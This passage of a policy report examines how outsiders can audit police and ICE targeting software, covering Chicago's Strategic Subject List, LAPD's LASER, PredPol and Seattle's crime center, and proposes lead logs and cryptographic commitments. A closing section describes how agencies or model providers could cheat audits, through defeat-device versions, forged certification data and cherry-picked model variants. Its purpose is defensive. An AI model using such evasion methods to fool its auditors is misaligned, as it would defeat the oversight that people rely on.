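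Officers may have trusted the score, or they may have understood the edit as an instruction from headquarters and obeyed it, knowing that a supervisor would probably reverse a release. Either explanation undermines the idea that human review makes the software's output unimportant. DHS relies on that idea when it exempts ELITE from the high-impact safeguards partly because officers check its leads before acting. The RCA evidence can't show that officers follow ELITE in the same way, but it is a good reason to ask for data before accepting the exemption.

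### What to ask about edits to targeting software

The RCA's history shows why a request for ELITE's change history should cover more than the address score. ICE changed the RCA's points for each factor, the severity of each offense, the cutoffs between risk levels, and the recommendation for each combination of levels. The man with two traffic offenses went from low to medium risk in 2014 because a cutoff changed, even though his points stayed the same. ELITE's equivalent settings include its filters, defaults and sort order. The memos explaining any changes may be even more useful, since the 2014 memo is what links the RCA's edits to the overrides.

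An auditor should also treat each edit as a possible change of policy, and ask who approved it, why, and which stated priority it was meant to serve. If ICE changed ELITE's default sort to put the highest address scores first instead of the most serious records, officers could start visiting different people the next day without new instructions, and the public would have no announcement to compare with the arrests.

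If the date of an edit is known, auditors could also use Hausman's method. It would work better on the leads officers select than on arrests, because an arrest can come weeks later, which would make a sudden change look gradual.

Override rates also need to come with software version numbers. If supervisors' rejections of ELITE leads fell from 25% to 5%, the leads might have improved, or ICE might have edited the software to suggest the people officers already preferred to arrest. In the second case, the lower rate would show only that the software's suggestions now matched the officers' preferences.

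## What audits of police target lists found

ICE used its detention score on people it had already arrested. Some US police departments have used scores to decide whom to watch or where to patrol, which is closer to what ELITE does. The best-known audits examined software that police in Chicago, Los Angeles and Plainfield, New Jersey, have since stopped using.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

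In 2012, Chicago police began using a model called the Strategic Subject List to find people likely to shoot someone or be shot. The Illinois Institute of Technology built it, and the police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). By 2016, the model gave a score from 0 to 500 to everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, almost 400,000 people.

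That aim covers both likely victims, who may need a warning or help, and likely shooters, whom the police may want to watch. Police couldn't tell from a single score which group a person was in.

The first version estimated only a person's risk of being killed, based on how many of the people arrested with them later became homicide victims. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated it for RAND, a research institute, in *Predictions Put Into Practice*. They obtained individual arrest records from the police, interviewed commanders in all 22 districts and sat in on 17 management meetings.

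The department put 426 people on the list in March 2013. It would not choose them at random, so the researchers compared them with similar people it had left off. Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. The listed people had more contact with the police and were almost three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though that figure is based on only nine arrests.

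The department explained that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects. Officers were therefore using estimates of who might be killed to look for shooters. The researchers learned this by talking to the police, and the arrest records alone wouldn't have shown it.

They also found that headquarters had given commanders no specific guidance on what to do with the names. Nobody mentioned the list in 69% of the presentations they watched at the meetings. The pilot therefore can't show whether a well-run program would have protected people. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* cites a review of two dozen evaluations in which most programs that combined direct warnings with offers of help clearly reduced violence. But only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the city's first list, so a program that relied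 on it would have missed nearly all of them.

### What the released scores showed

In 2017, after a legal dispute with the Chicago Sun-Times, the department released the scores of 398,684 people without their names. It kept the formula secret, so The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) estimated it with a regression. Each decade of age lowered the score by about 40 points. Past injury in a shooting or assault affected the score far more than an arrest for weapons or domestic violence did, and gang membership barely affected it.

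Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, found that age accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores, and concluded that the scores reflected little more than people's tendency to commit less crime as they get older. That conclusion is too strong, because a rare factor can greatly change a few people's scores and still explain little of the overall variation. Suppose one person in 100 has been shot, which adds 50 points to their score, while being ten years younger adds 40. Being shot then contributes about 25 to the variance in scores (0.01 × 0.99 × 50²), and age contributes 1,600 (40²) if people's ages have a standard deviation of ten years.

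The scores were more useful for checking the police's public statements. Police chief Eddie Johnson said in 2016 that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of the violence. The Times found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20% of that year's gun violence. A police spokesman said that only people with scores of 250 or above came to the department's attention. Posadas counted 287,404 people above 250, or 72% of the list, which is far too many for a force of about 12,000 officers to prioritize.

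Outsiders also made mistakes or got stuck because they lacked a full explanation of the data. Posadas counted 133,474 people with no arrests, but the inspector general later found that the police had arrested everyone with a score. Posadas's count was wrong possibly because the published factors covered only arrests for violence, drugs and weapons, so someone arrested only for shoplifting would seem to have a clean record.

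South Side Weekly found a teenager with the maximum score of 500 who had four drug arrests but no arrests for violence or guns, and who had never been shot. Miles Wernick, who designed the model, said the score reflected shootings among people arrested with him, and that the released data omitted this adjustment. The inspector general wrote that the number of such associates was no longer a factor in the released version, which is hard to reconcile with Wernick's account. The Times could predict scores very accurately overall with a regression, but such a regression can still fail for the 153 people with the maximum score, whom the police would most want to find.

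### The inspector general's findings in Chicago

The Chicago Office of Inspector General, which could read internal orders and question staff, found that police orders linked the scores to a program for prosecuting repeat offenders and to a strategy against gangs. In 2017 Jonathan Lewin, the deputy chief in charge of the project, had told South Side Weekly that the department used the scores only for "Custom Notifications", visits in which police offered people social services and warned them of heavier penalties if they committed more crimes.

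The model also left out many of the people it was meant to find. The department had no ID numbers for victims, so someone who had survived a shooting but had no arrests got no score, while a person arrested for speeding could get one. Yet past victims were among the people most likely to be involved in another shooting.

The department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and the model counted arrests even if the person was later acquitted. Staff also misunderstood the scores. One commander thought about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department had identified 16% as gang members.

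The department ended the program on November 1, 2019, almost three months before the inspector general published these findings. The program's federal funding had just run out, and as late as August the department still hadn't received the algorithm from the university, so it is unclear how much the criticism contributed to the decision.

A later model identified likely victims much better. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used Chicago police records to predict only who would be shot. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot within 18 months, about 130 times the city's average rate.

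### Los Angeles and its "chronic offenders"

The Los Angeles police began Operation LASER in one area of the city in 2011 and had extended it to 16 of 21 areas by 2018. Its stated goal was to reduce violent and gun crime. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, was intended to test whether the program's practices matched that goal, so it is the closest of these cases to a priority audit.

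Part of LASER was a list of "chronic offenders". Analysts used Palantir software and other police systems to review people's records, then gave them points. Under the rules from 2017, a person got:

- 5 points for being a gang member;
- 5 points for being on parole or probation;
- 5 points for each arrest for a violent crime in the last two years;
- 5 points for each incident involving a gun in the last two years;
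- 1 point for each "quality" police contact in the last two years, which staff explained as an interview connected to a gun incident.

A gang member on probation with three such contacts would get 13 points. Someone whose only record was a recent arrest for armed robbery would get 10, for one violent arrest and one gun incident, so the person with the less violent record would rank higher.

Each area also had to list at least 12 people. If an area had only five people with recent violent records, it would have to add seven others.

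The inspector general had the department's database of 637 people, but only 255 of the records showed points by category. Of those 255 people, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime.

These figures suggest a mismatch but don't measure it precisely. The inspector general calculated arrests by dividing points by five. Before 2017, a person got five points for having any violent crimes on record, so someone with several could appear to have one. Under the later rules, someone with no points could still have an older violent arrest. The review also reports violence and guns separately, so it doesn't show how many people had neither kind of arrest.

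Visits to eight areas produced clearer evidence. Three areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Five selected people based on officers' informal recommendations, and two didn't use the points. Across the whole database, 112 people had zero points.

The department said it had offered LASER as one of a set of tools, which areas adapted to their needs. The inspector general accepted that many areas had compelling reasons to adapt it. An area with few shootings and many burglaries might reasonably list burglars. But the department couldn't then treat the program there as a test of how to reduce violent crime. The people listed also faced police attention that the department had justified by the danger of violence.

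LASER also measured how long police spent in chosen high-crime zones, but the figure was misleading. Of the 138,498 hours recorded in 2018, 51% came from empty, parked police cars. Police in three areas had drawn a zone around a police building, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of the citywide total. The department argued that even a parked car can deter crime, but a car outside a police station is weak evidence that officers were patrolling the places they had promised to.

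The department had suspended the chronic offender list in August 2018, as the review was starting. It proposed limiting the list to people with a history of serious violent crime, dropping the points for gang membership and police contacts, and removing the minimum number of names. In April 2019, a month after the review came out, Police Chief Michel Moore decided to scrap the program, according to Police Magazine (2019).

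### Location predictions in Plainfield

Geolitica, a company known as PredPol until 2021, sold police daily predictions of where and when certain crimes were likely to happen. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the news organization The Markup, tested the company's 2018 predictions for Plainfield. The Markup had found the predictions on an unprotected server, and it got crime reports and patrol records from the city by request.

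The Markup needed the patrol records because officers who visit a location may prevent the predicted crime. Of the 38 police departments whose predictions The Markup had found, only Plainfield supplied enough of these records. The Markup excluded the 129 of 23,760 predicted locations that officers had visited, which left 23,631 predictions from February 25 to December 18.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted a prediction as correct if police had a report of the same type of crime within a 600-foot square around the predicted location during the predicted shift, which lasted just over 11 hours. The company's own squares were about 500 feet wide, so the test slightly favored the software.

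Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate of under 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

The success rate was bound to be low because the software made 80 predictions a day, while the city had only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, or about one a day. Even if every crime had matched exactly one prediction, the rate would have been only 1.4%. The share of crimes that the software predicted is more informative, and it was 10% (34 of 336). The Markup called this slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

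A better test would compare the software's choices with those officers would have made themselves. The Los Angeles inspector general describes an experiment in which crime was almost twice as likely to occur in places chosen by PredPol's algorithm as in places chosen by police analysts. The Plainfield result may therefore not apply everywhere.

Geolitica didn't respond to The Markup. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police said of the company's software, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all", and said the department had dropped it for that reason. But Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted locations. Guarino said he didn't know how the sergeant had reached his conclusions.

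When The Markup published its results, Geolitica was already planning to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking had hired Geolitica's engineers and was taking over its customers, but said it hadn't bought the prediction software.

The Markup tested whether the predictions were accurate but not whether they matched Plainfield's priorities, though the same data could have been used for both tests. The software made 10,141 predictions of burglary and 5,766 of robbery or aggravated assault, although the city had fewer burglaries (116) than robberies and assaults (139). If Plainfield had promised to put violent crime first, this mix of predictions would have been a reason to ask who chose it, even if every prediction had been right.

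### Seattle's Real Time Crime Center

Police platforms now often combine live video with records. Seattle's Real Time Crime Center, which opened on May 20, 2025 (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2025), is a recent example. *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) describes an audit that the Policing Project at New York University published in November 2026. Analysts at the Seattle center can watch more than 500 cameras, search police databases and use object-recognition software. They use these tools to direct officers and trace suspects' past movements.

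The auditors found that the center mostly helped officers respond to 911 calls. They also found that the police lacked formal written policies on matters such as when officers could use the center and how long it kept data. The object software also made mistakes; police told the auditors that a test search for a person in gray clothes had returned a pigeon.

The auditors made 19 recommendations. The most controversial would require a warrant to trace someone's movements after a crime is over, with exceptions for emergencies. KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026) notes that the auditors didn't say whether the city should keep or expand the center.

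Mayor Katie Wilson has defended the cameras as protection from "gun violence and serious crime". Neither Barnett nor KIRO 7 reports that the auditors compared the center's work with that aim. If most of the work starts with a 911 call, callers largely determine which incidents the center handles, so an auditor making that comparison would need to know which calls analysts chose to help with.

Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) reports that, across 220,000 responses to 911 calls, officers were three times as likely to make an arrest when they worked with the center's analysts. This figure doesn't show whether targeting matched the department's stated priorities, because the analysts worked on crimes from murder to car theft, and the increase could have come mainly from arresting more car thieves.

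The analysts may also have joined the calls that were easiest to solve, such as those with a suspect still nearby. As with ICE's reported success in locating more of its targets, an easier mix of cases could explain the difference even if the analysts contributed nothing. An auditor would have to compare similar calls with and without analysts to rule this out.

The day after the audit came out, Wilson announced that the city would extend the cameras to more areas, subject to a few of the audit's recommendations, Barnett reported.

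Other disclosures in 2026 give less detail about whom police choose. *Met Palantir pilot* (Adshead, 2026) found governance gaps in the data protection assessment for the London Metropolitan Police's trial of Palantir software. In California, the Chico police confirmed that federal immigration authorities had used the city's license plate readers as recently as that summer, according to American Community Media's *Chico PD Confirms ICE Access, Data Loss in New Report* (2026). Data that a city collects for its own priorities can therefore serve another agency's.

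### What auditors learned from each kind of access

| Audit | What the auditors could use | Mismatch with the stated aim | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, RAND | Police records, interviews and meetings | Officers treated likely victims as suspects | Had already moved to a newer version |
| Chicago, journalists | Released scores and some of the factors | The top scorers accounted for less violence than the chief's remarks implied | Ended the program two years later |
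| Chicago, inspector general | Internal orders, data and staff | Shooting victims without arrests got no score | Had already ended the program |
| Los Angeles | The list, its points and visits to stations | Some people had little or no violent or gun record | Ended the program |
| Plainfield | Predictions, crime reports and patrol records | Not tested; the predictions were mostly wrong | Had already dropped the software |
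| Seattle | Information from the police about the center | None reported; written rules were missing | Expanded the cameras with some new limits |

Auditors found the clearest mismatches when they could see who was on a list and ask officers how they had chosen or used the names. In Plainfield, The Markup had every prediction but no stated order of priorities to compare them with.

The Los Angeles database recorded many arrests and stops of people on the list, but for about half of all entries, even the inspector general couldn't tell whether LASER had prompted the action. Auditors of ICE, by contrast, can see the arrests but not the list of leads.

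Los Angeles is also the only case in which an agency clearly ended a program because of an audit. Officers still have to choose whom to target after a list ends, though, and they may go back to methods that are harder to check. The Chicago inspector general therefore advised the department to find out whether its officers' other ways of identifying people at risk were accurate. In Los Angeles, some of the weakest records were for people officers had recommended informally, without using the points.

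## Making a targeting system checkable from outside

The Los Angeles inspector general's review showed that it can be impossible to work out afterward whether a target list led to an arrest. An agency that wants outsiders to be able to check its priorities therefore has to record its choices as it makes them.

### What to fix before an operation

The agency first needs a ranking rule that it writes and dates before using it. For ICE, such a rule might have three groups:

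1. people with a conviction for murder, rape, robbery or aggravated assault;
2. people with any other conviction, or a pending charge for violence;
3. everyone else ICE can deport.

A team could pursue someone in a lower group only if it had tried every usable lead in the higher groups in the past 14 days, or if a supervisor approved an exception. A lead would be usable if its address score was at least 50. People can test this rule because it defines the groups, their order and when a team has run out of usable leads in a group.

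The agency should also keep every version of the rule, with the date of each change, the reason for it and the name of whoever approved it. If the old versions still work, an auditor can run last month's leads through two versions and count how many people change groups. The same test on ICE's detention score would have exposed the 2014 edit that reclassified some low-risk people as medium-risk.

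Before a team leaves, a supervisor should lock the list of people it intends to arrest. The software can then label any other arrest by the team as collateral, so the label doesn't depend on an officer's choice or a careless default. In Oregon, such a list would have contradicted the officer's false report that he had identified a passenger before stopping the car.

An office could get around this by listing everyone in an apartment complex, so the length of the list matters too. Ten arrests from a list of 12 names suggest that the team was looking for particular people, while ten from a list of 300 suggest that it targeted the whole complex.

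### A row for every lead

The log should have a row for each lead that officers saw, including those they passed over. Each row needs one code for how the person came to be a lead, such as a criminal record, a tip or an area search, and another for why officers did or didn't pursue them. Here are two invented rows from the same office:

| Field | Lead 48213 | Lead 48377 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 3 | March 3 |
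| Rule version | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Group | 1 (robbery conviction) | 3 (no conviction or charge) |
| Source of the lead | Criminal record | Area search on the map |
| Address score | 80 to 89 | 80 to 89 |
| Expected hours | 2 | 2 |
| Decision | Passed over | Pursued |
| Reason for the decision | No officers available | Close to another target |
| Hours spent | 0 | 1.5 |
| Result | None | Arrested (intended target) |

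The two people looked equally easy to find, and officers pursued the one in the lower group. "No officers available" is a weak explanation when officers had time for the other lead. One such pair proves little, so an auditor would collect every pair in which only one person had a violent conviction and officers pursued only one lead. The leads in each pair would come from the same office and day and have similar scores and expected hours.

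Suppose there are 200 such pairs, with no lead in more than one pair, and officers pursued the violent offender in 90 of them. If officers ignored convictions, the expected number would be 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 90 is no evidence that they put violent offenders first. Under a strict ranking, they should have chosen the violent offender every time unless a supervisor approved an exception. If supervisors approved exceptions in 30 of the other 110 pairs, 80 apparent breaches remain.

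Officers may learn which reason codes attract the fewest questions and use them regardless of accuracy. To check for this, an inspector could read a random sample of case files and assign codes without seeing the officers' codes. If officers entered "bad address" for 60 of 100 leads and the inspector found a bad address in only 25, that code would be unreliable.

Officers could still depart from this written rule by recording why, which is a response to those who will object that it takes away the judgment the 2021 Mayorkas memo left them. The agency should require a reason for every decision. If only departures needed one, officers might follow the rule merely to avoid paperwork, which is a risk with the UK's IPIC tool.

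Keeping the log would also take 12.5 minutes a day for an officer who reviews 50 leads and spends 15 seconds coding each one. The software could probably fill in most fields from its existing logs, leaving officers to enter only the decision and the reason.

### Publishing the results

The agency could publish monthly counts of leads, pursuits, hours and arrests for each office and priority group. It would need to define each figure and keep the definitions fixed. Giaritelli (2026), in *ICE arrests soar, but just how high remains unclear*, reported that the administration's varying totals had raised doubts about how many people ICE had arrested. DHS put the total at over 602,000 in July 2026, only about 7,000 more than in December, although ICE had been arresting around 30,000 people or more a month. The two totals may not cover the same agencies.

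Small counts can identify people, and readers can sometimes work out a hidden count from the other figures. Suppose an office arrested 47 people, with 2 in the first group, 5 in the second and 40 in the third. If the agency hides only the 2, readers can recover it by subtracting the 5 and the 40 from the total. To prevent this, the agency would have to hide a second number, combine two groups or publish the figures less often.

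To make evasion harder, the agency could delay publishing the individual rows and give address scores as ranges. It could publish the order of the groups immediately but might have to keep the exact scoring weights secret.

### An inspector with full access

One way to check a secret rule is to let an inspector with a security clearance see everything. The inspector could read the rule, use court records to check that a conviction belongs to the right person, and ask officers why they skipped a lead.

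Full access has to include the settings in use and the people who understand them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside examination of the social network's partly published code, lists the questions the auditors could not resolve without access to engineers or undisclosed settings. An inspector with ELITE's code but not its default filters could have the same problem.

The public has to trust the inspector, and the agency has to keep cooperating. A law could require ICE to send the inspector a continuous copy of the log, which would make it harder for the agency to cut off the inspector's access, as it did with the department's inspector general in 2025. Public trust also depends on who hires the inspector. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) criticizes the audits that EU law requires of social media platforms, because the platforms choose and pay the auditors, who rely on the platforms'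 own documents.

Some critics worry that any audit makes a harmful program look respectable. Seattle's mayor announced more police cameras the day after the camera center's audit came out. If a secret rule put farmworkers first and officers followed it perfectly, an audit that tested only consistency would find nothing wrong. Inspectors can reduce this risk by publishing the result of each test instead of issuing a certificate, and by describing whom the rule favors. These steps won't satisfy people who think ICE shouldn't be making these arrests at all, and a priority audit can't resolve that disagreement.

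### Proving something about a secret rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) explains how two cryptographic tools could be used to check a secret rule without asking an inspector to review every case.

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The agency runs a file through a mathematical function and publishes the short string of characters that comes out. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the string. If the agency later reveals the file and an opening key, anyone can confirm that they match the string, and it isn't practical to find a different file that also matches.

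The function has to mix in a random number. Otherwise, someone who knew that an envelope contained group 1, 2 or 3 could seal all three and see which string matched. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a design for checking language models, adds random numbers for the same reason.

The other tool, a zero-knowledge proof, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben is colorblind. Ben holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she would have to guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. In some proofs about software, the checker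 similarly tests the calculation at random points, where a false result would almost certainly fail.

ICE could combine the two tools as follows:

1. It publishes commitment A, which seals the ranking rule, somewhere with a reliable date, such as the Federal Register.
2. For each person, it publishes commitment B, which seals the data the software used, such as convictions and an address score.
3. It publishes commitment C, which seals the result, such as the person's place on the list.
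4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the result in C. Anyone can check this without opening the envelopes.
5. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order ICE to open them.

Suppose the secret rule adds 100 points to the address score of anyone with a violent conviction. A man with a manslaughter conviction and an address score of 62 gets 162, while a woman who overstayed a visa keeps her score of 97. If ICE put her ahead of him, it couldn't produce a valid proof that it had followed the rule.

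But if the sealed rule ranked people by address score alone, ICE could put her first and prove that it followed the rule. A proof of consistency doesn't show that the rule matches the declared priority. Kroll and colleagues point out that a proof can also cover a property of the rule, for example that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were different. ICE could similarly prove that nobody without a violent conviction can outrank someone who has one.

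Alternatively, an inspector could read the rule once, confirm that it matches the priority and sign commitment A. The proofs would then show that ICE kept using the approved rule instead of switching to another. Kroll and colleagues report such switches in US elections, where officials have often used updated, uncertified voting software in place of the certified version.

Publishing the commitment early also makes it harder to write a rule around particular people. Kroll and colleagues describe a corrupt tax authority that decides whom to audit, guesses what will be on their returns and then writes a rule that selects them. Having to seal the rule long before the returns arrive makes this much harder. The protection would be weaker at ICE, which already has records on many of the people it might pursue, so an inspector would need to look for suspiciously narrow conditions in the rule.

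Random samples need similar protection, because an agency could draw several and keep the most flattering one. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining a number the agency has already sealed with one from an outside source. ICE and the inspector could use this method to select leads for review without either controlling the choice.

Other researchers have designed systems for checking secret government decisions. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes one for court-approved surveillance, in which judges, police and companies publish commitments, prove that their actions were consistent and calculate combined statistics without pooling their records. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system that lets the public audit secret records against secret rules and makes it impossible to back-date an entry.

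More recent work covers machine learning. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets a developer prove that a model was trained on a sealed dataset by a stated method. It works for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees. Such proofs can require a lot of computing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an earlier system that worked only for logistic regression, and its developers still wanted to reduce the computing it needed. A short points rule should take much less computing to prove than a large model.

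### What the proof can't show

The proof can't show that the data are accurate. If ICE's database attaches a robbery conviction to the wrong man, the proof will still confirm that the software correctly ranked him as a robber.

It also can't show what officers did with the list. Even if the list were perfectly ranked, they could start at the bottom, and only records of their visits and arrests would reveal that.

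A field office might also ignore the software and work from its own spreadsheet. To detect this, Congress could require a published commitment before every planned arrest. If an office reported 500 planned arrests and only 380 had an earlier commitment, the other 120 targets would have come from outside the software.

An agency could also publish a commitment that it can't or won't open. Everyone would then know that the agency had broken the rules, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could punish the agency and assume that the missing file would have counted against it.

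Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because bias often comes from social processes outside the code. For example, a rule that prioritizes people with arrest records will repeat any bias in whom the police arrest, even if ICE applies it consistently.

### How an agency could cheat an audit

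Volkswagen programmed its cars' engine software to defeat emissions tests. An enforcement agency could similarly show auditors a version of its software that puts violent offenders first while officers use another version on their phones.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies how to catch organizations that give auditors different answers from those they give everyone else. It proves that an organization can always appear both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor will compare its answers with. The auditor therefore has to keep the comparison data private. Even then, the organization can hide some unfairness if it changes few enough answers.

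In ICE's case, an inspector could copy 50 rankings from officers' phones without warning and compare them with the version ICE provided for the audit. If ICE had altered a random 10% of the rankings in the audit version, the chance that none of the 50 would be among them is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). If ICE knew which 50 the inspector had copied, it could leave those unchanged and alter others.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a cryptographic way to hide which cases an auditor checks. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases, and the auditor retrieves some of the answers without the provider seeing which, so the provider has to make the whole set look good. The auditor would still need to confirm that the answers came from the software officers use, for instance by checking them against a commitment.

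An agency could also manipulate the data it gives auditors. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how an organization can select records that make it look fair while staying close to the real data, and how well statistical tests detect this. ICE might, for example, leave out some of the violent offenders whom officers passed over. An auditor could check for missing records by comparing the number of rows with totals ICE had published before it knew about the audit.

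Cryptographic proofs don't solve this problem if the agency knows the test in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and then score below 30% on new data of the same kind. The provider cheats by forging data to suit the audit, then honestly training the model on it. Six of the nine published certification methods reviewed in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

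Their remedy is to test the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. ICE could seal the formula for ELITE's address score, and an auditor could then test it on visits officers made afterward.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes a form of cheating that is harder to detect. Suppose a company builds 20 equally accurate versions of an address score, and the agency picks the one that ranks people in a certain neighborhood highest. An auditor who reran the code on the same data would reproduce the chosen version and find nothing wrong. The developer would have to register in advance how it would build the versions and choose between them, so that an auditor could check the code and data against that plan.

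The log needs protection from later changes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes signed logs with outside witnesses, in which any rewriting would break a mathematical check. The paper analyzes a hypothetical case and doesn't test the design in practice.

A signed entry can still be false, so auditors also need a second source to check it against. *Hearsay* (2026) compared records of what AI agents had done with a separate ledger. In one test, its checks caught 109 of 115 alterations, including 43 of 44 omissions. For ICE, the second source could be vehicle locations or jail booking records. This method would still miss a decision that nobody recorded.

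### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some of these measures. For example, organizations that use "high-risk" AI will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months and assign people to oversee the system. High-risk uses include some in policing and migration, such as assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime or migrate irregularly.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers migration and describes a separate grace period that can benefit existing systems.

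The Act has gaps even once the duties apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in law enforcement counts as high-risk. Software that only estimates where someone lives might not fall under any of the listed high-risk uses. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not cover a tool like the UK's IPIC.

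Registration under the EU AI Act won't help the public much. High-risk systems go into an EU database, but under Article 49, entries for policing and migration go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. Those entries also leave out the description of the system's data and logic that public entries must include. The Act doesn't require any agency to publish its ranking or compare that ranking with its arrests.

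US federal safeguards for high-impact AI don't require a ranking rule or a log of passed-over leads, and DHS has exempted ELITE from them. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE haven't met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. In 2024, GAO found that DHS didn't verify whether the entries in its AI inventory were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries GAO examined wasn't. Kocher notes that Republicans in Congress didn't attach basic transparency requirements to their latest large funding bill.

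Democrats in Congress have proposed several bills that would go further:

- The DHS Surveillance Technology Moratorium Act, which Representative Daniel Goldman introduced in June 2026, would pause certain surveillance and data analytics contracts until DHS meets requirements for public audits and reports. LegiScan's *DHS Surveillance Technology Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine sponsors, all Democrats, and no action since the House referred the bill to three subcommittees on July 7.
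- The Stop ICE Intimidation Act would block money for expanded surveillance until ICE tells Congress whom it targets, how it uses its databases and how long it keeps data, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers challenge ICE surveillance expansion as questions mount over DHS oversight*.
- A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Summer Lee would require a civil rights office in every federal agency that uses AI. The offices would report to Congress, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

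The second bill comes closest to a priority audit because it would require ICE to disclose whom it targets. But if ICE could comply with a written summary, outsiders would still have no individual records to test.

States generally can't regulate a federal agency's operations directly, but they can require their own police to keep logs like the one above, and can often set conditions on access to state records. A state could, for example, let ICE search its driver records only if ICE gave a reason code for each search.
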